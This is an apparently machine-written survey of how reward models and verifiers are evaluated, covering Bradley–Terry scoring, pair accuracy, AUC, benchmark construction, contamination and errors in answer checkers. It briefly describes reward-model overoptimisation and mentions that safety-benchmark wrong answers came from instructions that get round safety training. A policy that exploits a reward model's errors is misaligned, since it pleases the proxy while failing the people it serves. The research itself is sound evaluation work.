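# Evaluating reward models and supervision schemes: sampling, base rates and synthetic benchmarks

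## Reward models, supervision schemes and how they are tested

A *reward model* is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's output. The score is meant to reflect the output's quality or how much people would prefer it. The system that produced the output is the *generator*, nowadays usually a large language model, and the outputs are things like answers to questions, mathematical solutions or pieces of code. A *supervision scheme* is any procedure for producing feedback on such outputs, such as marking final answers against an answer key or having two models argue before a judge. A reward model is often part of a supervision scheme, and is often trained on labels that a scheme produced.

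Developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or afford to have people read millions of outputs. Testing a reward model means measuring how well its scores substitute for human judgement, and the result depends a good deal on the testing method.

### Learning from preferences

To train a reward model, developers usually start with comparisons in which a person or another language model reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models on two collections of such comparisons, one with 270,000 pairs and the other with 80,000. Developers then take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a single number, and train the whole model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

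The rule that links scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two answers and $r$ for the score. Then

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The probability that the judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. This penalty is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2, so most of the adjustment to the model comes from pairs that it ranks badly wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a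 theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every preference probability unchanged. Adding a different constant for each prompt would also make no difference in training, because each training pair compares two answers to the same prompt. A user can therefore learn very little from a raw score of 3.2, which may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another.

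### Verifiers, judges and scores for single steps

A *verifier* only judges whether an output is correct. Some verifiers are programs, such as software tests. Others are models trained on outputs individually labeled correct or incorrect, rather than on preference pairs. Lambert calls the trained kind an outcome reward model. Its score is an estimated probability that the output is correct, so a developer can turn it into a yes/no verdict by choosing a threshold, such as 0.5. Applying such a threshold to a Bradley–Terry score would be risky without further calibration.

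A language model can also act as the judge without any special training. The developer gives it instructions, the prompt and the answers, and asks for a verdict. Lambert reproduces the instructions for MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark. They tell the judge to give a short explanation, then choose the first answer, the second or a tie, and not to favour an answer for its length or position. Lambert reports that such judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks. The 2025 leaderboard of Malik and colleagues only partly supports this. A trained reward model with 8 billion parameters came first with 84.1, but judges came second, third and fifth. On the mathematics questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 89.8 against the leader's 77.6.

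Finally, a *process reward model* scores each step of a solution rather than the whole solution. It needs its own test because, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, telling right final answers from wrong ones and finding the faulty step are different abilities.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) treats software tests, majority votes among a model's own answers, language-model judges and reward models all as verifiers. It describes any verifier that gives a yes/no result by the same two error rates, so the differences in how they are built matter less for much of what follows.

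### What the scores are for

An evaluation should inform a decision, commonly either *best-of-N* selection or reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N candidate outputs for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, leaving the generator unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the generator is called the *policy*. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The algorithm usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

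When a reward model is used for best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, past some point a higher score no longer brings higher quality and may bring lower quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this *overoptimisation* and measured it in both cases.

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning depend on somewhat different properties of a reward model. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the highest scores. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, claims that, in general, a reward model need only rank outputs correctly, and concludes that the Bradley–Terry formula is sound but not necessary. For reinforcement learning, correct ranking seems too weak a requirement. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is very slow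 when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks every one of them correctly. For example, two reward models might put the same four answers in the same order, but one spreads its scores from −1 to 1 while the other gives the three likeliest answers nearly equal scores. The two would be interchangeable for best-of-N but could behave very differently in training.

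Some of these proofs, including the proof that training can be slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an inaccurate one, assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output. But Razin and colleagues also ran experiments on ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the results fit the theory. They normalised the reward scores first, so differences in scale alone don't explain the effect.

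### A minimal evaluation

In the simplest evaluation of a reward model, the evaluator collects prompts, samples candidate outputs for each, and gives every output a *reference label* (the verdict taken as true). The evaluator then scores the outputs with the reward model and computes a summary number from the scores and labels.

RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with four answers, exactly one of them right. One mathematics prompt gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The right answer describes it as acute and scalene, and the three wrong ones describe it as obtuse. Suppose a reward model gives the right answer a hypothetical score of 2.1 and the wrong answers 2.6, 0.4 and −1.0. How well has it done?

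One summary is *pair accuracy*, the share of output pairs in which the reward model scores the better output higher. The right answer outscores two of the three wrong ones, so pair accuracy on this prompt is 67%. RewardBench 2 counts a prompt as a success only if the right answer scores highest of the four, so this prompt is a failure. Random scores would get 50% by pair accuracy and 25% by RewardBench 2's rule, so numbers from two benchmarks can't be compared without checking which rule each one uses.

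Evaluators also differ in smaller scoring choices. Razin and colleagues average within each prompt before averaging across prompts, and they count a tie between a better and a worse output as an error. Other evaluators give a tie half a point. RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, although one has 160 prompts and another 495, so a single prompt in the smaller domain moves the final score about three times as much as one in the larger.

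Pair accuracy also depends on which pairs are used to measure it. Razin and colleagues stress that during training a reward model scores only *on-policy* outputs, meaning outputs sampled from the language model being trained, so accuracy on a benchmark of other models' outputs may be misleading.

### Error rates, the ROC curve and AUC

When each output is either correct or incorrect, evaluators can count how many are correct. The table below shows 100 invented outputs sorted by the score a reward model gave them.

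| Score | Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18 | 7 |
| Medium | 9 | 21 |
| Low | 3 | 42 |
| Total | 30 | 70 |

The *base rate*, written π, is the share of candidate outputs that are correct, here 30%. Accepting only outputs with a high score lets through 18 of the 30 correct outputs, a *true positive rate* of 60%, and 7 of the 70 incorrect ones, a *false positive rate* of 10%. Lowering the threshold to accept medium scores as well, with the same reward model, raises the true positive rate to 90% (27 of 30) and the false positive rate to 40% (28 of 70).

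The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) shows all such thresholds, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. Here it runs from (0%, 0%), where the developer accepts nothing, through (10%, 60%) and (40%, 90%), to (100%, 100%), where the developer accepts everything. The area under this curve, the *AUC*, is 0.825 for the table above. A model that scored at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

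The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is how *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it. The table gives 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect output. The correct output scores higher in 1,512 of them and ties in 441. Counting each tie as half a point gives 1,732.5 out of 2,100, which is again 0.825.

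AUC is nearly the same measure as pair accuracy, but evaluators often compute it over pooled outputs from all problems, so some comparisons are between a correct answer to an easy problem and a wrong answer to a hard one. A reward model can get many of these comparisons right just by giving higher scores to everything on easy problems. Iyengar found this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Problems that the generator solved more often also had higher average scores, and the AUC was 0.79 over the pooled outputs but 0.75 within problems. Best-of-N compares only candidates for the same problem, so 0.75 is the relevant figure for that purpose.

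Each of the two rates is calculated from only correct outputs or only incorrect ones, so the mix of the two does not affect the calculation. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) therefore treats the rates as describing the verifier independently of the generator. The arithmetic is right, but this treatment is somewhat optimistic in practice. Iyengar's model lets both rates vary from problem to problem, since a verifier may well be more lenient on some problems than on others, and the rates then change with the generator.

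### Two verifiers

Suppose a developer must choose between two verifiers that return only yes or no. Verifier A accepts 95% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. Verifier B accepts 80% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones. The developer tests both on the same 4,000 outputs, 8 for each of 500 problems, of which 30% are correct.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted (of 1,200) | 1,140 | 960 |
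| Incorrect outputs accepted (of 2,800) | 840 | 280 |
| All outputs accepted | 1,980 | 1,240 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 57.6% | 77.4% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 77.5% | 87.0% |

B gives the right verdict more often than A, but a verifier that rejected everything would be right 70% of the time. This is one reason evaluators also report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on correct outputs and the accuracy on incorrect outputs. A much larger share of the outputs B accepts are correct. However, B rejects 240 correct outputs while A rejects 60, and that difference could matter most if correct outputs are rare and hard to produce.

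Suppose instead that the developer keeps drawing from this pool until the verifier accepts an output. With A, this takes about two draws on average, and the accepted output is correct 57.6% of the time. With B, it takes a little over three draws, and the accepted output is correct 77.4% of the time. Whether B is worth the extra draw depends on what a draw costs and on the consequences of accepting a wrong answer.

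On the ROC graph, A is above and to the right of B, so neither is better on both rates. They might even be the same underlying model with two different thresholds. If A has a hidden score that the developer could access, raising the threshold might make A perform much like B, or better, but the yes/no counts are not enough to determine this.

The answer also depends on five things the table doesn't show, which are explained below: which prompts and which generator produced the 4,000 outputs, who judged 1,200 of them correct, whether 30% is close to the base rate in use, how many candidates the verifier will choose among, and whether 500 problems are enough to tell A and B apart.

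## Choosing prompts and sampling candidate outputs

Evaluators who want to score 4,000 outputs must first choose the prompts, the models that answer them, how many answers to draw and which ones to keep. These choices can change a reward model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. RewardBench 2 is a useful example because Malik and colleagues describe their choices in detail and tested some alternatives.

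### New prompts and reused prompts

*RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2, pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. Many of its prompts came from existing tests of language models, and several later benchmarks also reused existing prompts. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) took its mathematics prompts from MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. Half of the benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) came from five existing tests, including MATH.

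Reusing these tests is attractive because they come with answer keys or software tests, so a program can check any number of new outputs. An ordinary user's question, such as how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, has no answer key, so the evaluator must find another way to establish which answers are right.

The drawback is contamination, because the language model inside the reward model may have seen the problem and its solution in training. It could then recognise a right answer without being able to judge one. Evaluators usually defend a reward-model benchmark by showing that its scores predict how well language models do on other tests once the reward model has selected their outputs or been used to train them. Malik and colleagues also worry that if the benchmark shares questions with those tests, some of the agreement may come from the overlap.

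Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations that users had agreed to share through WildChat, a project that collects real chatbot use. They sorted the conversations by quality and topic, compared them with twenty common tests to rule out overlap, and cut an initial set of about 3,000 prompts to 1,865. The main exception is the safety prompts, which come from CoCoNot, a published collection of requests that a model should decline at least in part.

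| Domain | Prompts | Source of prompts | Wrong answers | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Users | Natural and induced | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Users | Natural | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Users | Natural | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot | Natural and induced | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Users | Induced | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Written for the benchmark | Induced | 81.2 |

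*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the problems in a fixed benchmark may enter training data after release. One remedy is to rewrite the problems. DyCodeEval, for example, uses several language-model agents to change the setting of a programming problem while preserving its logic. Another remedy is to collect new data. The other half of Frick and colleagues' benchmark consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, and the same site can supply a new set at any time. Once the benchmark changes, however, the evaluator has to rerun every older reward model before comparing it with a newer one.

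Candidate outputs, like prompts, can leak into a reward model's training data. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) mentions contamination as a concern for any benchmark built from AI-generated data, including RewardBench and RM-Bench. A reward model may have trained on text from the same source.

One sign of contamination is that scores on an old benchmark stop tracking scores on a new one. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own models, which they had tuned for other purposes. They take this as a possible sign that those developers had fitted their models to the older version.

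Leading models also scored at least 20 points lower on the new version, but the change from two answers to four could account for much of that fall. If its errors were independent, a reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would put the right answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time (0.9³). Errors on the same prompt probably cluster, so the real figure should be higher.

### Which models write the answers

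The mathematics part of RewardBench paired a correct human-written solution with an incorrect one from GPT-4. The human solutions were typically shorter and less detailed, and reward models scored above 95% accuracy. *AceMath* (2024) suggests that the difference in style may partly explain those scores. RewardMATH, a later benchmark by Kim and colleagues, pairs GPT-4's rewrite of a correct solution with nine incorrect solutions from various models, and most reward models scored around 30% or lower on it.

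Here the number of answers alone cannot explain the fall. A reward model with 95% pair accuracy and independent errors would score the correct answer above all nine wrong ones 63% of the time. Either RewardMATH's wrong answers were much harder to spot, or the reward models had relied on signs of who wrote each solution in RewardBench, and probably both are true.

Liu and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks that take the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. This is an easy way to get pairs with a known order, but a reward model can do well by rewarding the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o for nearly all of their answers, both right and wrong. For mathematics and code, they sampled it repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. For chat, they got it to insert factual errors.

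Liu and colleagues give an example about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly mentioned quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. Liu and colleagues then made short, long, and long formatted versions of every answer and compared correct and wrong answers in every combination of styles. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, even a leading reward model averaged 46.6% accuracy, below the 50% expected by chance.

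Using a single generator does not remove every such cue. Frick and colleagues tested a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which got 31% of pairs right on one set of programming problems. If it prefers the longer answer, as its name implies, then a rule that prefers the shorter answer would get about 69%. Only one of the 15 reward models and judges in the comparison did better than that. A length baseline takes almost no compute to run, and a high or very low score shows that length helps predict which answer in a pair is correct.

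Another problem is that reward models tend to favour outputs from the model they were built on. Malik and colleagues had eight language models answer 977 prompts and compared how reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu ranked the answers. (Tulu is an open model family that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama.) Each group of reward models ranked its own family's answers somewhat higher than the other groups did. The researchers compared ranks because raw scores from different reward models have no common scale. Since every group ranked the same answers, they could detect this bias without knowing which answers were better.

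The experiment does not establish why this happens. One plausible reason is that a reward model scores text using much the same internal features that its base model uses to generate it. Training data also matters. One of the two preference collections contained Tulu's own answers, and reward models trained on it favoured Tulu more. But the base model still had an effect when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data.

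Reward models tend to favor outputs from the model family they are built on. If a benchmark took all its right answers from Llama and all its wrong ones from Qwen, Llama-based reward models would score higher and Qwen-based ones lower, even if neither group judged any better. RewardBench 2 limits this effect by using a pool of 20 models, so that a family's outputs can appear among both right and wrong answers and the bias can partly cancel. How much it cancels depends on how balanced the outputs are. In the Factuality domain, four of the nine models in the pool are Llama models or Tulu models built on Llama.

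The alternative is to take all the answers to a prompt from one model, so that any family bonus applies to every candidate. Malik and colleagues tried this for Factuality and found no clear difference in difficulty, and scores from the various designs correlated above 0.85. They kept the mixed design for Factuality but used one model per prompt for precise instruction following, where an answer has to obey a constraint, such as avoiding a certain letter, and also be good. If the answers came from different models, a clumsy one that obeyed the constraint might be compared with an excellent one that didn't, and it would be unclear which should score higher.

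A large pool can also bring back the problem of comparing strong models with weak ones. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used WildChat prompts and 14 generators chosen from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards. In the helpfulness half of the benchmark, answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro won 1,393 of their 1,595 pairs, and answers from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model, lost 1,238 of 1,514. A reward model that could recognise these two models' answers would get most of those pairs right without judging their content.

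### Natural and induced errors

An evaluator who needs wrong answers can collect a model's natural mistakes or instruct it to make mistakes. Frick and colleagues argue for natural errors because these are what a reward model has to detect in use, while manufactured errors may be recognisable. Malik and colleagues found that natural errors were the hardest for reward models to detect in the Factuality domain, but they had too few, so for somewhat over half of the domain they told a model to insert subtle mistakes.

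The leader's scores in the table above fit this result. They are lowest in the two domains with only natural errors and highest in Focus, where every wrong answer is induced. Malik and colleagues produced the wrong answers in Focus by having a language model alter the user's question slightly and then collecting answers to the altered version. For example, one wrong answer to a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945 discusses the environmental effects instead. The domains also differ in subject, so this comparison is only suggestive. The Factuality experiment is better evidence because it held the subject fixed.

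Wrong answers to safety prompts become harder to collect as generators improve. Most recent models refused the CoCoNot requests correctly, so Malik and colleagues had to add older and deliberately permissive models and use instructions that get round safety training. Many of the wrong answers therefore come from models unlike those a developer would train today, and the leader's score of 96.7 may be a poor guide to performance on harder cases.

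### How many answers per prompt

| Benchmark | Answers compared | Score by chance |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 50% |
| RM-Bench | 2 at a time, in nine style combinations | 50% |
| RMB, pairs | 2 | 50% |
| RMB, lists | 3 to 6 | 17% to 33% |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 in five domains | 25% |
| RewardMATH | 10 | 10% |

Two answers per prompt take the least work to label, and any reward model or judge can compare them. With more answers, random guessing scores lower, which leaves a wider range of scores for separating poor reward models from good ones. Zhou and colleagues tested the same reward models on pairs and on lists in which one winner had to beat every loser. Scores on the lists were 17.5% lower on average and varied more between reward models.

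Sampling more answers per prompt also makes the test more like best-of-N selection. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt from each of four models. A large sample is more likely to contain a right answer, but it is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model badly overrates, which a test with two answers will rarely include. A language model acting as a judge can't easily compare 32 answers at once, so Frick and colleagues tested judges on five pairs from each set of 32, each pair with one right and one wrong answer.

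Many questions have more than one good answer, so the usual design of one right answer among several wrong ones doesn't cover them. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 does, with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every correct colour above every incorrect one. It also earns credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between its highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. A reward model that scored red far above green could teach a policy to answer "red" every time.

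### What difficulty filters do to a score

Prompts whose 32 answers are all right or all wrong have to be dropped, because they can't be used to test whether a reward model scores right answers above wrong ones. With a few exceptions, Frick and colleagues also dropped prompts with under 10% or over 90% right answers, leaving those with 4 to 28 right answers out of 32. They wanted to remove very easy prompts, as well as right answers that a model had guessed on multiple-choice questions with nonsensical reasoning.

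Zhou and colleagues removed helpfulness prompts that Vicuna-7B already answered well, which helps to explain why Vicuna lost so often in their data. They also kept only pairs whose scores differed by less than 2.5 on a five-point scale.

Filters of this kind help to separate reward models that would otherwise all score near the top, but the resulting score measures accuracy only on harder prompts. Suppose 60% of a developer's prompts are easy and 40% are hard. Reward model C judges 95% of easy pairs and 65% of hard pairs correctly, while reward model D judges 90% and 70% correctly. C is more accurate overall, by 83% to 82%, but D scores higher once the easy prompts are removed. The filtered benchmark ranks the two models correctly on hard prompts but would mislead this developer, whose prompts are mostly easy. Publishing accuracy before and after filtering would reveal the problem, provided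 the evaluator has labeled the easy prompts too.

Most RewardBench 2 domains include a prompt only if it has one correct and three incorrect answers, so a question that every model in the pool answers correctly drops out unless someone induces errors. This requirement also fixes the share of correct answers at 25%, regardless of the generators' success rate.

### An experiment on which test sets predict results

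In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested several of these choices to see which make accuracy more informative. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels at random for each. Each model then served in turn as the *gold reward model*, which stands in for human judgement, with the other nine as imperfect proxies, giving 90 gold–proxy pairs.

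For each reward model they optimised a Llama-3-8B policy in two ways. One was best-of-N with N set to 1,280, which required about 35 million sampled outputs. The other was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measured success as

$$\frac{\text{gold score after optimising the proxy} - \text{gold score at the start}}{\text{gold score after optimising the gold model} - \text{gold score at the start}}$$

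If the gold score starts at 1 and rises to 3 when the policy optimises the gold model directly, but to 2.5 when it optimises the proxy, the result is 0.75. This means that optimising the proxy gives three quarters of the improvement that optimising the gold model gives.

A proxy's accuracy on RewardBench's prompts and answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. So accuracy was informative, but proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results. Wen and colleagues also scored the policy from the most accurate proxy by its rank, giving 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, so the most accurate proxy was often not the best one to use.

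They then replaced RewardBench's answers with outputs from one model at a time, including the model they were optimising. The table shows the Spearman correlations and their spread across 64 resampled test sets.

| Source of test outputs | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench answers | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3-8B, the optimised model | 0.644 ± 0.038 | 0.648 ± 0.047 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 ± 0.042 | 0.580 ± 0.037 |
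| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 ± 0.030 | 0.603 ± 0.039 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 ± 0.035 | 0.527 ± 0.036 |

Outputs from the optimised model gave the lowest correlation for best-of-N and the highest for PPO. Wen and colleagues conclude that sampling from that model may not be necessary. The PPO results perhaps support the practice slightly more than their conclusion suggests, although the advantage over the original answers is smaller than the spread.

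A separate experiment gives another reason not to read much into the PPO column. Wen and colleagues used the same ten reward models but varied the penalty for drifting. With no penalty, the correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment, which also had no penalty. They don't explain the gap. If it reflects variation between PPO runs, that variation is as large as the whole range of the column. A moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.67, perhaps because it kept training more stable.

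The quality of the test outputs mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues ranked many outputs per prompt by gold score and built pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most informative pairs for best-of-N combined a middling output with a poor one, while those for PPO combined a very good output with a middling one. They suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to score higher-quality outputs accurately.

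Matching the evaluation prompts to the downstream task helped predict best-of-N results. Reward model accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. This pattern disappeared with PPO, where the correlation for mathematics was 0.15, possibly because a policy trained on all categories together carries changes from one category to another.

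### Five outputs or two

Wen and colleagues recommend more outputs per prompt. With five outputs instead of two, the correlation between accuracy and results rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the spread for two outputs, which was 0.039 and 0.047. The average improvement over 64 test sets may well be real, but an evaluator who builds one benchmark couldn't count on seeing it. The more dependable benefit is that the spread fell by more than half, to 0.015 and 0.018. Replacing accuracy with other measures of ranking agreement raised the correlation by at most about another 0.02.

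That comparison gave the larger sets more data, since five outputs form ten pairs. When Wen and colleagues held the total number of outputs fixed, adding outputs per prompt still generally worked better than adding prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew. Beyond about 5,500 outputs, more data made little difference.

The choice between more prompts and more outputs per prompt changes again once labelling effort is counted. Wen and colleagues measured that effort in pairwise comparisons, made by simulated annotators whose mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry model. Sorting five outputs takes about seven comparisons, so 7,000 comparisons would cover 7,000 prompts with two outputs each or about 1,000 prompts with five. Extra outputs per prompt still helped for best-of-N, but when comparisons were few, the benefit shrank quickly as outputs were added. For PPO, extra outputs brought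 no significant advantage. If a program checks each answer instead, going from two outputs to five takes only two and a half times as many checks, rather than about seven times as many comparisons.

### Why equal accuracy can give unequal results

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict in the simplest case, where a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent random noise and both follow a normal distribution. Let $\sigma_r^2$ be the variance of the gold score and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. When selection raises the proxy score by some amount, the gold score rises on average by a fraction $d$ of that amount. They computed the relation between $d$ and pair accuracy numerically, but it simplifies to

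$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{180^\circ}$$

A proxy with 75% accuracy should therefore deliver half of its apparent improvement, and one with 90% accuracy about nine tenths. In this case, a developer can predict that fraction from accuracy alone.

The experiments did not follow the formula closely. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-N selection became stronger, but with another it fell for nearly all proxies, including some about as accurate as those in the first group. Under the formula, returns can diminish but the gold score cannot fall, so the proxies for which it fell must have had errors that were not independent of the gold score. Strong selection favors outputs with such errors, and average accuracy over a test set can easily fail to reveal them.

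### Must the test outputs come from the policy?

Wen and colleagues have doubts about on-policy test outputs, but Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on other models' outputs may mislead. Razin and colleagues' experiment shows how far accuracy on the two kinds of output can diverge. They trained five reward models on mixtures of on-policy pairs and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of other models' outputs. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true preferences.

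| Share of on-policy training pairs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model that performed best on UltraFeedback performed worst on the outputs it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this pattern of results worked poorly for training and tended to cause overoptimisation.

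Still, on-policy accuracy was also a weak predictor. Across six reward models, its Spearman correlation with the true improvement after one pass through the training data was 0.20, compared with −0.54 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. Six models is a very small sample, and one was a perfectly accurate reward model that Razin and colleagues had deliberately altered to give nearly equal scores to different outputs. Training with it was slow, as their theory predicts, which lowered both correlations.

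The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Wen and colleagues' main experiments, the reward models differed only in how many training labels had been flipped at random. Random flips should reduce a reward model's accuracy by a similar amount on all kinds of output, so a test on Mistral's outputs would detect the damage about as well as a test on Llama's. Razin and colleagues' reward models were trained on different outputs, and each did best on the kind it was trained on, so the source of the test outputs matters when comparing them.

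Developers choosing among published reward models are usually in the second situation, since different teams train on different data. Wen and colleagues tested other kinds of difference in an appendix, but only for best-of-N. Accuracy predicted results markedly less well among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among those built on different base models. They did not repeat the comparison of output sources for either group, so their evidence against on-policy testing doesn't extend to these cases.

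*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models trained on a policy's own outputs with reward models trained on outputs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Policies trained with the first kind won 26.8% of comparisons judged by a language model, and those trained with the second kind won 22.4%. This is further evidence that a reward model's performance depends on which model's outputs it was trained on. It gives some support to Razin and colleagues, though indirectly, because the experiment varied the training data rather than the test data.

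A developer who already has a policy should therefore test reward models on its outputs, especially when the candidate models have different training data. A public benchmark can't do this for everyone, because each user has a different policy, and Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model changed from one policy to another. Even a developer's own test set goes out of date during training, because outputs sampled at the start become less typical as the policy changes. If Wen and colleagues are right about PPO, the reward model's judgement of unusually good outputs matters most. A developer can address both problems by sampling many outputs per prompt at the start, keeping some pairs from the top of the quality range, and sampling again from later versions of the policy.

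## Deciding which outputs count as correct

Each sampled output needs a reference label. The label may come from an answer key, software tests, human or model judgments, or experts who mark every step of a solution. All of these methods mislabel some outputs, and most are biased either toward accepting wrong outputs or toward rejecting correct ones.

### Answer keys

A rule-based answer checker extracts the final answer from a solution and uses hand-written rules to decide whether it equals the answer in the key. The rules can't cover every way of writing an answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note that a checker may treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different answers. They tested three popular checkers on solutions to problems from four mathematics collections. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth, after comparing 1,000 of them with human verdicts.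 More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, 78% on one difficult collection, and under 60% on general science questions.

The checkers also did worse as generators improved. One checker accepted 92% of the correct answers from two strong reasoning models and a much larger share of those from weaker models. Strong models solve problems with complicated answers, which the rules handle badly, so a rule-based checker probably understates the gap between strong and weak generators.

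In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) took 226,000 solutions that a checker had rejected and had two language models compare each one with the answer key. The models agreed that 38.5% of the solutions were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that 199 were correct. The checker had most often rejected correct solutions because of differences in language, formatting and notation.

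The 38.5% figure is a share of rejected solutions, so it can be much larger than the share of correct solutions that a checker misses. Suppose 700 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and a checker accepts 86% of them and none of the wrong ones. It rejects 98 correct outputs along with the 300 wrong ones, so about 25% of its rejections are mistakes. A perfect verifier would accept those 98 outputs, and an evaluator who trusted the checker's labels would report a false positive rate of about 25% for that verifier.

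The checker's settings also affect which answers count as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of four configurations of common checkers. Depending on the configuration, they accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. The audit also found a rare false positive, in which a checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

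### Software tests

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. An incorrect program passes if none of those inputs triggers its bug, so tests mostly err by accepting incorrect programs.

The share of accepted programs that are wrong is fairly low in programming contests, whose organisers write tests to catch wrong submissions. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), AI agents wrote new tests for problems from the contest site AtCoder and exposed faults in 2.9% of the sampled submissions that the official tests had accepted. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 bug fixes that differed from the reference fix but passed tests from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, and found that four (1.85%) were wrong. The paper also cites a rate of 6.5% in another sample of 101 programs.

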